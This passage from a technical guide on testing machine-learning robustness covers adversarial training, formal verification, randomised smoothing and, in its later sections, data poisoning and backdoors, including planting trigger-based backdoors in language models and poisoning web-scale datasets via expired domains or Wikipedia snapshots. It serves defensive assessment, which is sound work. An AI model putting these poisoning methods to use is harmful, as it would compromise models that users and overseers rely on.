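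Bunzel measured this loss of accuracy for all 186 models on RobustBench. On average, they score between 7.7 and 29.5 points lower than the best ordinary model of any design, depending on the test set and budget. This comparison exaggerates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Where Bunzel could find the accuracy of the same design after ordinary training, the average loss was between 4.0 and 14.0 points. On ImageNet, where every model had such a match, it was 8.5 points. The ordinary ImageNet results come from older training recipes, so the loss might be larger compared with the best current recipe.

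Hardening lowers the accuracy of the company's classifier on clear photographs from 97% to 94%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the original classifier misreads every attacked sign and the hardened one misreads 46% of them. Hardening then adds three errors per 100 ordinary signs and prevents 54 per 100 attacked ones. It reduces total errors only if more than about 5% of all signs are under attack, and attacks on a road-sign display are unlikely to be that common.

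Errors that an attacker chooses may do more harm than ordinary ones. If each is 100 times as harmful, hardening reduces overall harm once about one sign in 1,800 is under attack. The company can substitute its own estimates, and if attacks turn out to be rarer than the break-even rate, a cross-check against the stored map may be the better choice. If the company keeps the hardened version, it would need to repeat the fog test, because the earlier results were measured on a different model.

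## Proving that no small change alters the output

The company's hardened classifier correctly classifies 540 of 1,000 photographs after both attacks, but it may still misclassify some of the 540 under a change within the budget that neither attack found. Trying every change is impossible because, with ε = 4/255, each of the 12,288 numbers in a photograph can take up to nine values, and the number of possible pictures can have more than 11,700 digits.

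A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once. It establishes that the answer stays correct for every change within a stated region around a stated photograph. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier reads correctly with such a guarantee. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. (Guarantees against altered training images need other methods.)

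### What the international standard covers

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of the 24029 series, divides verification into three steps. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a statement that is either true or false, and runs a tool to check it. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample (an input within the region that breaks the requirement) or no conclusion. An inconclusive result is not evidence that the requirement holds or that it fails.

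The standard applies this to stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, the four properties that the draft of Part 3 also uses. A question about stability can be closed, such as whether the answer holds for every change up to 4/255, or open, such as how large the changes can get before the answer differs. Either way, the tester has to state the inputs covered, the outputs considered and the property expected. Reachability also needs a model of the system's surroundings. For software that advises pilots, this model describes how each turn changes the aircraft's positions. If the model involves no chance, the analysis shows whether a collision can occur. Otherwise, it gives the probability of a collision.

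ISO/IEC name several families of method:

- Solvers treat the network as a set of equations and inequalities and search for an input that breaks the requirement. They are exact but slow on large networks.
- Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it, such as a range for each number. It is faster but more often inconclusive.
- Reachability analysis works out which states a system can get into over several steps.
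- Model checking explores the states of a system with a memory, such as a network that reads a sentence word by word. The tester may first have to train a simpler model that imitates the network, and a proof about the imitation does not automatically hold for the original.

The standard also distinguishes local properties, which concern the inputs close to one test input, from global ones, which concern all possible inputs. Global properties are practical when each input value has a meaning, such as the distance to another aircraft. Nobody can write down which combinations of 12,288 pixel values show a road sign, so proofs for image classifiers are usually local. The company therefore needs a separate proof for each photograph, and its certified accuracy is still an estimate from a sample, with a confidence interval.

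The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, but a note below the definition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to react to informative changes. The note appears to have the relationship backwards.

### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest form of abstract interpretation is interval propagation, which a reader can carry out on a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*:

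*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 0.5)

score = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.35

The two hidden units use the function max(0, *z*), called ReLU, which is the most common choice in image networks. The score represents the lead of the right class over a wrong one, so the answer is right as long as the score is positive. At *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4 the score is 0.35. Suppose an attacker may move each input by up to 0.1. The calculation goes forward through the network:

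1. *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. *a* − *b* is smallest when *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, and largest when *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3. So *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. *a* + *b* − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does *h*₂.
4. The score therefore lies between 0 + 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 and 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.75.

The lower bound of −0.05 is negative, so the result is inconclusive. The bound is not a counterexample, because no input produces it. The smallest *h*₁ requires *b* = 0.5, but the smallest *h*₂ requires *b* = 0.3.

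In this region, *a* − *b* and *a* + *b* − 0.5 are never negative, so the score is 2*a* − 0.85. Its true minimum is 0.15, at *a* = 0.5, so the network is robust throughout the region.

Interval propagation is sound (rounding errors aside, it never proves a false claim) but incomplete (it can fail to prove a true one). It needs little more computation than running the network twice. In a deep network, however, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the bounds soon become useless unless the developer trained the network to keep them narrow.

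### Tighter bounds and splitting

A better method tracks how each unit depends on *a* and *b* instead of storing only a range. In the example, *b* cancels out, and the method finds the exact minimum of 0.15.

The difficulty begins when a unit may be either on or off. If each input can move by 0.15, *a* − *b* runs from −0.1 to 0.5, and max(0, *a* − *b*) has a kink inside that range. The tool replaces the kinked function with a straight line that never lies above it. Any line α(*a* − *b*) with α between 0 and 1 will do, but the choice matters:

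| Each input may move by | Intervals | Line with α = 0 | Line with α = 1 | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 (no line needed) | 0.15 (no line needed) | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At 0.15, only the line with α = 1 gives a proof. No proof exists at 0.20, because *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2 give a score of −0.05. The network withstands any movement below 0.175.

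Even the best line may leave a gap in a larger network. Branch-and-bound closes it by dividing the problem into cases. With movements of 0.1, the tester can split the range of *b* into 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.5. Interval propagation then gives a lower bound of 0.05 in each half, and the two proofs together cover the whole region. A tool can also split on a unit, treating *a* ≥ *b* and *a* < *b* separately, because the unit has no kink within either case.

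A verifier that can keep splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample is called complete. This can take a long time, because each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion. Good tools discard most cases early, but no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Splitting on inputs is impractical for photographs, because halving the range of each of the 12,288 numbers gives 2¹²²⁸⁸ boxes. Tools therefore tend to split on inputs when there are few inputs and on units when there are many.

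The number of parameters in a network is only a rough guide to how much computation a proof needs. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch between on and off as the input changes, which makes the same property harder to prove. Allowing only smaller changes to the input makes a proof easier, because fewer units can switch.

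### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned ten points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

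The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
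| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The aircraft problems show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first posed them, verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within the time limit.

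The road-sign networks are the closest to the company's product, but no tool proved a single case for them. Their designers restricted most of the parameters to two values to save memory and energy. The test used three photographs for each of three networks, with five budgets from 1 to 15, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255. Nine photographs are too few to estimate accuracy, and these networks are unusual. Still, the best of the three scored 96% on German road signs, so a good score evidently doesn't make a network easy to verify.

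The overall 94% doesn't predict success on ordinary photographs either. For the 100-class task, the benchmark's organisers removed photographs that a simple method could already verify. Other benchmarks contain artificial problems. α,β-CROWN handled a 138-million-parameter network without a failure, but on only 18 problems, some of which changed a single pixel.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, show that proofs are harder to find than counterexamples. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then computes straight-line bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

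### Wrong answers and rounding

Verifiers can have bugs of their own. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer attributes at least partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although two researchers built it in two months largely by giving instructions to an AI coding assistant.

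These counts are minimums because a false proof is exposed only if another tool finds a real counterexample, whereas anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it. Some benchmarks are designed to catch false proofs. One converts 100 logic puzzles with known solutions into networks. Another places counterexamples where gradient attacks rarely find them, and the winner's one error occurred there. Ladner and colleagues name a better long-term solution, which is to make each tool write out its proof so that others can check it. Until then, an assessor should ask for a second, independently written verifier to be run on at least a sample of the photographs.

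The assessor should also check what "verified" means for the tool in use. SobolBox can report that a property holds when its search for extreme outputs finds no violation, but its developer calls these results unsound. NNV and n2v include both exact methods and methods with only probabilistic guarantees.

Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the running program. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. The order of additions can therefore change a result, and two programs that run the same network may produce slightly different scores. In a small network, such differences would not overturn a proved lead of 0.15, but they might overturn a lead of one ten-millionth.

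The competition changed its rules because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the requirement by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and the rules would accept both results. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of standard software. A counterexample that satisfied the output condition only to within 0.0001 still earned points but did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the standard software also rounds.

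The company should verify the reduced-precision classifier that runs in its cars and treat a proof with a tiny margin as inconclusive. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers, for example, state that its results on ordinary processors are sound for floating-point arithmetic.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified training trains a network to improve both its answers and its proof bounds. Kaulen used it to train six image classifiers for the 2026 competition, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares one of these classifiers with the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, at the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

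| Network | Clean images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on RobustBench | 93.6% | At most 75.3%, from attacks |
| Network with certified training | 57.2% | At least 35.5%, from proofs |

The 40-point difference comes almost entirely from the networks, since the verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided. The second network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.5% and 36.8%. Certified training lowered its accuracy so much that it classifies fewer clean images correctly than the other network does under attack. A buyer has to choose between a higher figure that a better attack could reduce and a lower one that is guaranteed for every attack within the perturbation budget.

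The trade-off is milder at smaller budgets. At 2/255, a network of the same design reached 83.5% accuracy on clean images and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version reached 85.4% and 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. Across the six networks, the undecided cases alone used about 35 days of computing. Any report of certified accuracy should state the time limit and the share of undecided cases.

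The road-sign company runs a verifier on the 540 photographs on which its attacks failed, also with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. (These figures are invented.) The verifier has to include the classifier's rounding step. For instance, if a value could round to either 120 or 128, the verifier can treat it as a range from 120 to 128.

The verifier proves 212 photographs safe, finds counterexamples for four and leaves 324 undecided. The certified accuracy is 21.2%, and the true robust accuracy on these photographs lies between 21.2% and 53.6%. The new counterexamples lower the accuracy under attack from 54.0% to 53.6%, with a lower confidence limit of 50.5%. This still just meets the company's claim of 50% accuracy after a list of attacks, but the classifier would have fallen far short of a claim of 50% certified accuracy.

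### Randomised smoothing

Another method needs only the network's outputs to give a guarantee, so it works for models of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its usual form in *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized smoothing*. The tester adds random noise to every pixel value in a photograph, runs the classifier, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and takes the most frequent answer. The classifier and this vote together form the smoothed model.

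Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning answer with probability *p*, which must be above one half. The vote then stays the same for every change whose L2 size is smaller than

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

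The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between two classes is flat. If noise moves the photograph across the boundary 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.58. An attacker who moves the photograph that far puts it on the boundary, where half of the noisy copies fall on each side. No other shape of boundary lets a smaller change reduce the winning answer's share of the noisy copies to one half.

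The guarantee is statistical because the tester can only estimate *p*. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the estimate is 0.99, but the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.976 and the radius shrinks to 0.49. Even if all 1,000 answers match, the radius is only 0.62, and 100,000 matching answers raise it to just 0.95. At this confidence level, a test on 1,000 photographs may include about one false guarantee.

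The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so it doesn't cover the company's cars if the company tests with smoothing but installs the original classifier. Installing the smoothed model would mean running the classifier perhaps 1,000 times for each of the 15 photographs of a sign. The classifier would also have to classify very noisy pictures, since σ = 0.25 corresponds to about 64 on the scale from 0 to 255. Training on noisy photographs helps but usually lowers accuracy on clean ones.

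The radius is also in the wrong units for the company's claim. Changing every number in a photograph by 4/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, three times the radius of 0.58. If every number may change, that radius covers a change of only about 1.3/255 to each. Reaching 1.74 with the same noise would take about four trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way. The company could double the noise instead, but its classifier might then be unable to read the signs.

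### Regions that do not describe fog

A proof covers only the region that the tester specified, and a small limit on the change to each pixel excludes most of the changes that occur on a road. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, a sign 60 metres away keeps about 41% of its contrast. A pixel that differed from the grey of the fog by 100 therefore changes by 59, far more than a limit of 4 allows. Raising the limit to 59 would not help, because the region would then include images for which the original label is wrong.

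The tester can instead describe fog by a formula with one variable, the visibility, and place the formula in front of the network as an extra layer. The verifier then covers every visibility from 100 to 1,000 metres for that photograph. Several competition benchmarks work in a similar way. In one, a generating network produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 problems. Another covers camera movements in a room, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

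Such a proof is only as realistic as the formula, so the company still needs its photographs of real fog. There is no such formula for road signs in another country.

The same problem affects text. In the sentence-classification benchmark, a large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small network that takes 30 of them as input. The region it checks is the smallest box containing the numbers for a set of reworded sentences. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that corresponds to no sentence.

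### Transformers

Most language models and many newer image models are transformers, networks that use a step called self-attention to weigh each part of the input against the others. ISO/IEC identify self-attention as the hardest part to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) says the whole field is at a very early stage.

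Self-attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. The product of two varying quantities is a curved surface, which flat bounds fit poorly. For example, if *x* lies between 1 and 3 and *y* between 2 and 4, then 4*x* + *y* − 4 is an upper bound on *xy*. It is exact at *x* = 1, *y* = 4, but at *x* = 3, *y* = 2 it gives 10, while the product is 6. Another flat upper bound, 2*x* + 3*y* − 6, is exact at *x* = 3, *y* = 2 but gives 8 instead of 4 at *x* = 1, *y* = 4.

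An earlier method always used the first bound. Liu and colleagues take the smaller of the two at each point, which is tighter but no longer flat. They write this minimum with the ReLU function so that they can reuse the straight-line bounds developed for ordinary networks. They tested the method on 1,400 problems with ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including the small language model TinyBERT. The bounds were tighter for most problems but took longer to compute.

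The transformers in the competition were also very small, with two or three layers, and the budget was only 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems, while a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. That may be a real advance, but it needs confirmation from another tool because ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. A false proof would also probably go unnoticed here, since the proposers had removed the photographs on which a strong attack succeeded.

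*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests models up to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to see whether small changes to the numbers representing a text can alter the next word. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the false guarantees that the researchers had seen, but lowered the share of texts certified at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. No false guarantee appeared in 450 checks with the higher factor, but the checks covered only 150 different texts and relied on random samples and attacks to find errors. They provide good experimental evidence for the guarantees but do not prove them. The changes tested are also far smaller than those a chatbot's users can make, since users can rewrite the whole prompt.

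## Testing for poisoned training data, backdoors and leaks

Fog tests, pixel attacks and proofs all start with a trained model and change its inputs. Data poisoning does its damage earlier, by altering the data used to train the model. In an example from NIST, an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". A yellow sticker on a real stop sign is then enough to make the model classify it as a speed limit sign.

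A classifier with this backdoor would score as well as a clean one in the accuracy and fog tests, because none of the road-sign company's test photographs shows a yellow square. An assessor could expose the backdoor by testing the classifier on photographs that contain the trigger, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

### Lower accuracy, chosen errors and backdoors

Attackers poison data for different purposes, which call for different tests. An attacker who wants to make a model useless can swap the labels of many training photographs. This lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a normal accuracy test reveals it, provided the test data are clean. If the attacker had mislabelled the test photographs in the same way, the test would count the model's errors as correct answers.

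In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on a few chosen inputs, such as the speed-limit sign outside one school, and doesn't have to touch the sign. Even if the company's test set included that sign, 15 misread photographs would lower accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. A backdoor is more flexible because it works on any sign to which the attacker adds the trigger.

### How attackers reach the training data

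Research on poisoning long assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this was realistic. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images for themselves. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at the old address. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60.

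To measure the possible damage, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, 0.00025% of the collection, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also found a way to poison copies of Wikipedia. The site archives its English articles twice a month in a predictable order, so an attacker can vandalise an article just before the archiving software reaches it. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the archive keeps it. The researchers searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains and found none.

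*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model. A team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At the standard 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

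The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the team fine-tuned an existing chatbot to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. The chatbot still refused harmful requests containing a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who guesses almost the right trigger may see nothing unusual.

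The backdoors in these experiments triggered simple behaviours. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or produce insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer.

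The study is still a good reason for assessors to express limits on poisoning as numbers of items, not percentages. For the 13-billion-parameter models, a seemingly strict limit of 0.01% poisoned data would allow 26 million poisoned tokens, about 60 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The road-sign company's claim is better in this respect because it specifies a number of images (10).

### Checking where data and components came from

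The assessor should start by checking the origin of the data, because this doesn't require guessing what the attack looks like. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that in practice changes whenever anyone alters the file. The company records a hash when each photograph arrives and computes it again just before training. If the two hashes differ, the file changed in between.

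Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing hashes with web datasets so that users can detect changed files, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they had examined adopted the idea. Checking hashes causes many false alarms, however, because harmless resizing or recompression also changes the hash. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed noticeably since its release the year before, and a strict check would have rejected nearly half of the collection. The researchers saw nothing malicious in the sample of websites they inspected. A company that keeps its own copy of the data avoids this problem.

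A matching hash shows only that a photograph has not changed since someone recorded the hash. The company therefore also needs to know who took each photograph, who labelled it and when. An assessor cannot establish this by inspecting a small sample. If 299 randomly chosen records are all sound, the assessor can be 95% confident only that no more than 1% of all records are bad, which could still be 400 of the 40,000 photographs. If ten photographs were poisoned, the assessor would have to check about 10,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Software should therefore check every record, and people should examine the ones that fail.

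The same reasoning applies to a pre-trained network. The assessor can use the publisher's hash to confirm that the download is the released file, but not that the network was trained on clean data. The assessor should ask for the exact version, the publisher's identity, the sources of the training data and a list of later modifications. If any of this information is unavailable, the assessor should note that in the report, because the later tests are weaker substitutes.

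### Screening the data

Screening means searching the data for suspicious items. The simplest method looks for doubtful labels. The company uses the same five-part split as in cross-validation and checks each part with a model trained on the other four. It flags every photograph for which the model confidently predicts a different label from the one in the data. This works for isolated errors, but it can miss a large group of poisoned photographs. If stop signs with yellow squares appear in all five parts, each model learns the trigger from its training data and predicts the same wrong label, so the photographs are not flagged.

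Some attackers leave the labels correct but alter the photographs slightly, so that the model learns a false association from photographs that look normal. To find the altered photographs, the tester can examine the network's internal representation of each one, which is the list of numbers the network computes before assigning a class. Poisoned photographs in a class often share a feature that the others lack, so the tester finds the direction in which the class's representations vary most and inspects the photographs at either end.

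If 40 of the 1,000 photographs labelled "speed limit 80" were poisoned and 35 of those were among the 60 most extreme, inspecting those 60 would find most of the poisoned ones. (These and all later figures for the company are invented.) But ten poisoned photographs might be too few to affect the main direction, and an attacker who expects this test can try to make them blend in. A supplier who says it screened its data should therefore state what share of known poisoned items the method found and how many clean ones it flagged.

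### Retraining with planted samples

To obtain known poisoned items, the company has to plant them itself. It can then also measure how many an attacker would need:

1. Choose a trigger and a target class, here a yellow square and "speed limit 80".
2. Add the square to a set number of training photographs of other signs and change their labels to the target class.
3. Run the full training procedure.
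4. Add the square to 1,000 test photographs of other signs and count how many the model reads as "speed limit 80". This share is the attack success rate.
5. Repeat with different numbers of planted photographs, several times for each number, and keep the resulting models away from the product.

The company turns screening off for these runs to see what happens if an attack gets past it. The runs use the original classifier, which is much quicker to train than the hardened version. The hardened version would need its own runs.

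| Planted photographs | Accuracy on clean photographs | Attack success rate, median of five runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 0.4% | 0.2–0.7% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3% | 1–9% |
| 20 | 96.9% | 31% | 6–58% |
| 40 | 97.0% | 88% | 79–94% |
| 80 | 96.9% | 98% | 96–99% |

The first row is a control. The square hides part of some signs, so even a clean model occasionally reads them as 80. With 40 planted photographs, a thousandth of the training data, the backdoor works most of the time and accuracy on clean photographs doesn't change. Results with 20 planted photographs vary widely between runs, which is why one run for each number of planted photographs isn't enough.

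No outside contributor supplied more than ten photographs, so one person alone would achieve little with this trigger, but four working together could control the display. A better-designed attack might need fewer photographs, so the experiment shows only the minimum an attacker could do. It also does not show whether the company's real data are poisoned.

### Scanning the finished model

A scanner examines a finished model for signs of a backdoor. Scanning may be the only option for a buyer who does not have the model's training data. The largest evaluation of scanners was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, with NIST and other laboratories. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results. Research teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. One training collection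 contained 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors.

Most successful scanners used one of two approaches. In weight analysis, the scanner computes statistics of the model's parameters, such as their averages and extremes, without running the model. A second model, trained on many clean and backdoored examples, then uses these statistics to predict whether the model has a backdoor. One such scanner distinguished backdoored from clean models with an AUC of 0.95 or more in five of seven rounds. The AUC was only 0.75 for models that locate objects in images, and 0.72 in one of three rounds on malware detectors. The method is fast, but it works less well on large models, where a backdoor can be spread across many tiny parameter changes.

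In trigger inversion, the scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the road-sign classifier, it would search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier label photographs of all other signs as "speed limit 80", then do the same for each of the other 39 classes. If the patch usually has to cover 200 of the 4,096 pixels, but 14 are enough for one class, that class is suspicious. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as models grew, although it needs far more computation.

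*BackdoorBench*, which Wu and colleagues released in 2022, tests nine defences against eight attacks and mainly reports accuracy and attack success rate after a defence is applied. These scores help a developer choose a defence against known attacks, but they do not measure how often a defence would detect a backdoor in an unknown, downloaded model.

### Unfamiliar backdoors

Scanners are much less reliable on backdoors unlike those used to develop them. Reese and colleagues ran scanners built for one round of image classifiers on two other rounds. Many that did well on the round they were built for did poorly on the others, although one team's later scanners transferred better. Adapting scanners from images to language required substantial new work.

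Scanners can also be less accurate when a backdoor's trigger works less reliably. In a round on large language models, every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the best scanners from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. When the evaluators tried these scanners on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and was close to guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical scanner's AUC by less than 0.05. The language-model result comes from too few models to give a precise estimate, but it is a warning because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied with one that works less often.

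How well a tool can reconstruct a backdoor's trigger also depends on the trigger's form. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to reconstruct the triggers of 16 backdoors in one image classifier, and 100 people tried to recognise the results from a list of eight options. From the reconstructions of one tool, designed mainly for patches, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley. Only 5% recognised two triggers that changed the texture of the whole picture, which is fewer than would be expected from guessing.

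Testing for backdoors also has a theoretical limit. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer could use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the clean and backdoored versions has no practical way to find even one input on which they differ.

The road-sign company can test a scanner on the models it made with planted photographs. The scanner finds nine of the ten models with 40 or 80 planted photographs but only one of the five with 20. When the company replaces the yellow square with a slight colour tint over the whole photograph, the scanner finds two of ten equally strong backdoors. It also flags one of 20 clean models. Without these figures, a negative scan of the real product would be hard to interpret.

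As with the detector of foreign signs, most of a scanner's alarms are false when backdoors are rare. If a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

### After an alarm

When a scanner flags a clean model, it may still have found a real weakness. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can acquire "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. If a scanner finds a small patch that makes the model read most signs as "speed limit 80", an attacker can use the patch whether or not anyone planted the weakness. The company should print the patch, put it on real signs and measure the effect, as it did with the computed stickers, and treat the question of who caused the weakness separately.

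Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair as the share of the attack success rate it removed times the share of normal performance it kept. On image classifiers, deleting suspicious connections scored 0.52, while a method that had learned from known backdoored models scored 0.97. Language models were harder to repair. In results from late 2024, the repair with the best overall score left triggers working about 66% of the time. Another lowered this to about 41%, but the repaired models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell to 25%, about what guessing would give.

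Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. A defender who still has data with a reliable history should discard the suspect classifier and train a new one on that data.

### A guarantee by majority vote

The company's third claim requires a guarantee against changes to any ten training images. In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed a way to obtain such guarantees. In its version, the company splits its 40,000 training photographs into 50 separate parts of 800 each and trains one model on each part. The 50 models then vote on every sign.

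An attacker who alters one training photograph affects one part and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 38 models answer "speed limit 50" and 12 answer "speed limit 80". In the worst case, each altered part moves one vote from 50 to 80. Altering any 12 parts therefore leaves "speed limit 50" ahead by at least 26 to 24, no matter how many photographs the attacker alters in each. Altering a 13th could tie the vote at 25 to 25, and the rule for ties would then decide the answer. To withstand changes to any ten parts, the winning answer needs a lead of at least 21 votes, or 20 if the rule for ties favours it.

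The guarantee depends on two details that an assessor should check. The company must assign each photograph to a part by a rule that doesn't depend on the photograph's content. Otherwise an altered photograph could move from one part to another, so ten alterations could affect 20 models. The models also must not share anything the attacker could influence. If all 50 start from the same downloaded network, a backdoor in that network could affect every vote.

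Splitting the training data this way lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fiftieth of it. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's vote of 50 models classified about 70% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. For about half of the test images, the vote was guaranteed to stay correct even if an attacker inserted or removed any nine training images.

With the voting system, the road-sign company's accuracy falls from 97% to 86%, and 66% of the test photographs are classified correctly with a guarantee against ten altered images. The lower confidence limit for that 66% is about 61%, even if the 15 photographs of each sign count as a single observation, so the voting system meets the 60% required by the third claim. But it cannot meet the first claim, which requires 92% accuracy in fog. The guarantee does not cover the single classifier now in the cars, so neither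 version satisfies both claims. For the single classifier, the company has to rely on provenance checks and the planted-sample results.

### Leaks when every answer is correct

A model can reveal its training data while giving correct answers, so a leak doesn't lower its performance. Assessors still test for leaks alongside robustness, partly because Article 15 of the AI Act lists attacks on confidentiality with poisoning and evasion, and prEN 18282 includes confidentiality in its testing clause. They also do so because poisoning and many leaks both depend on how strongly individual training examples influence a model, and because a stolen copy of a model makes evasion easier.

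Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarial training, which makes classifiers more robust to manipulated inputs, could also make them reveal more about their training data. A developer who hardens a model should therefore repeat the confidentiality tests as well as the accuracy tests.

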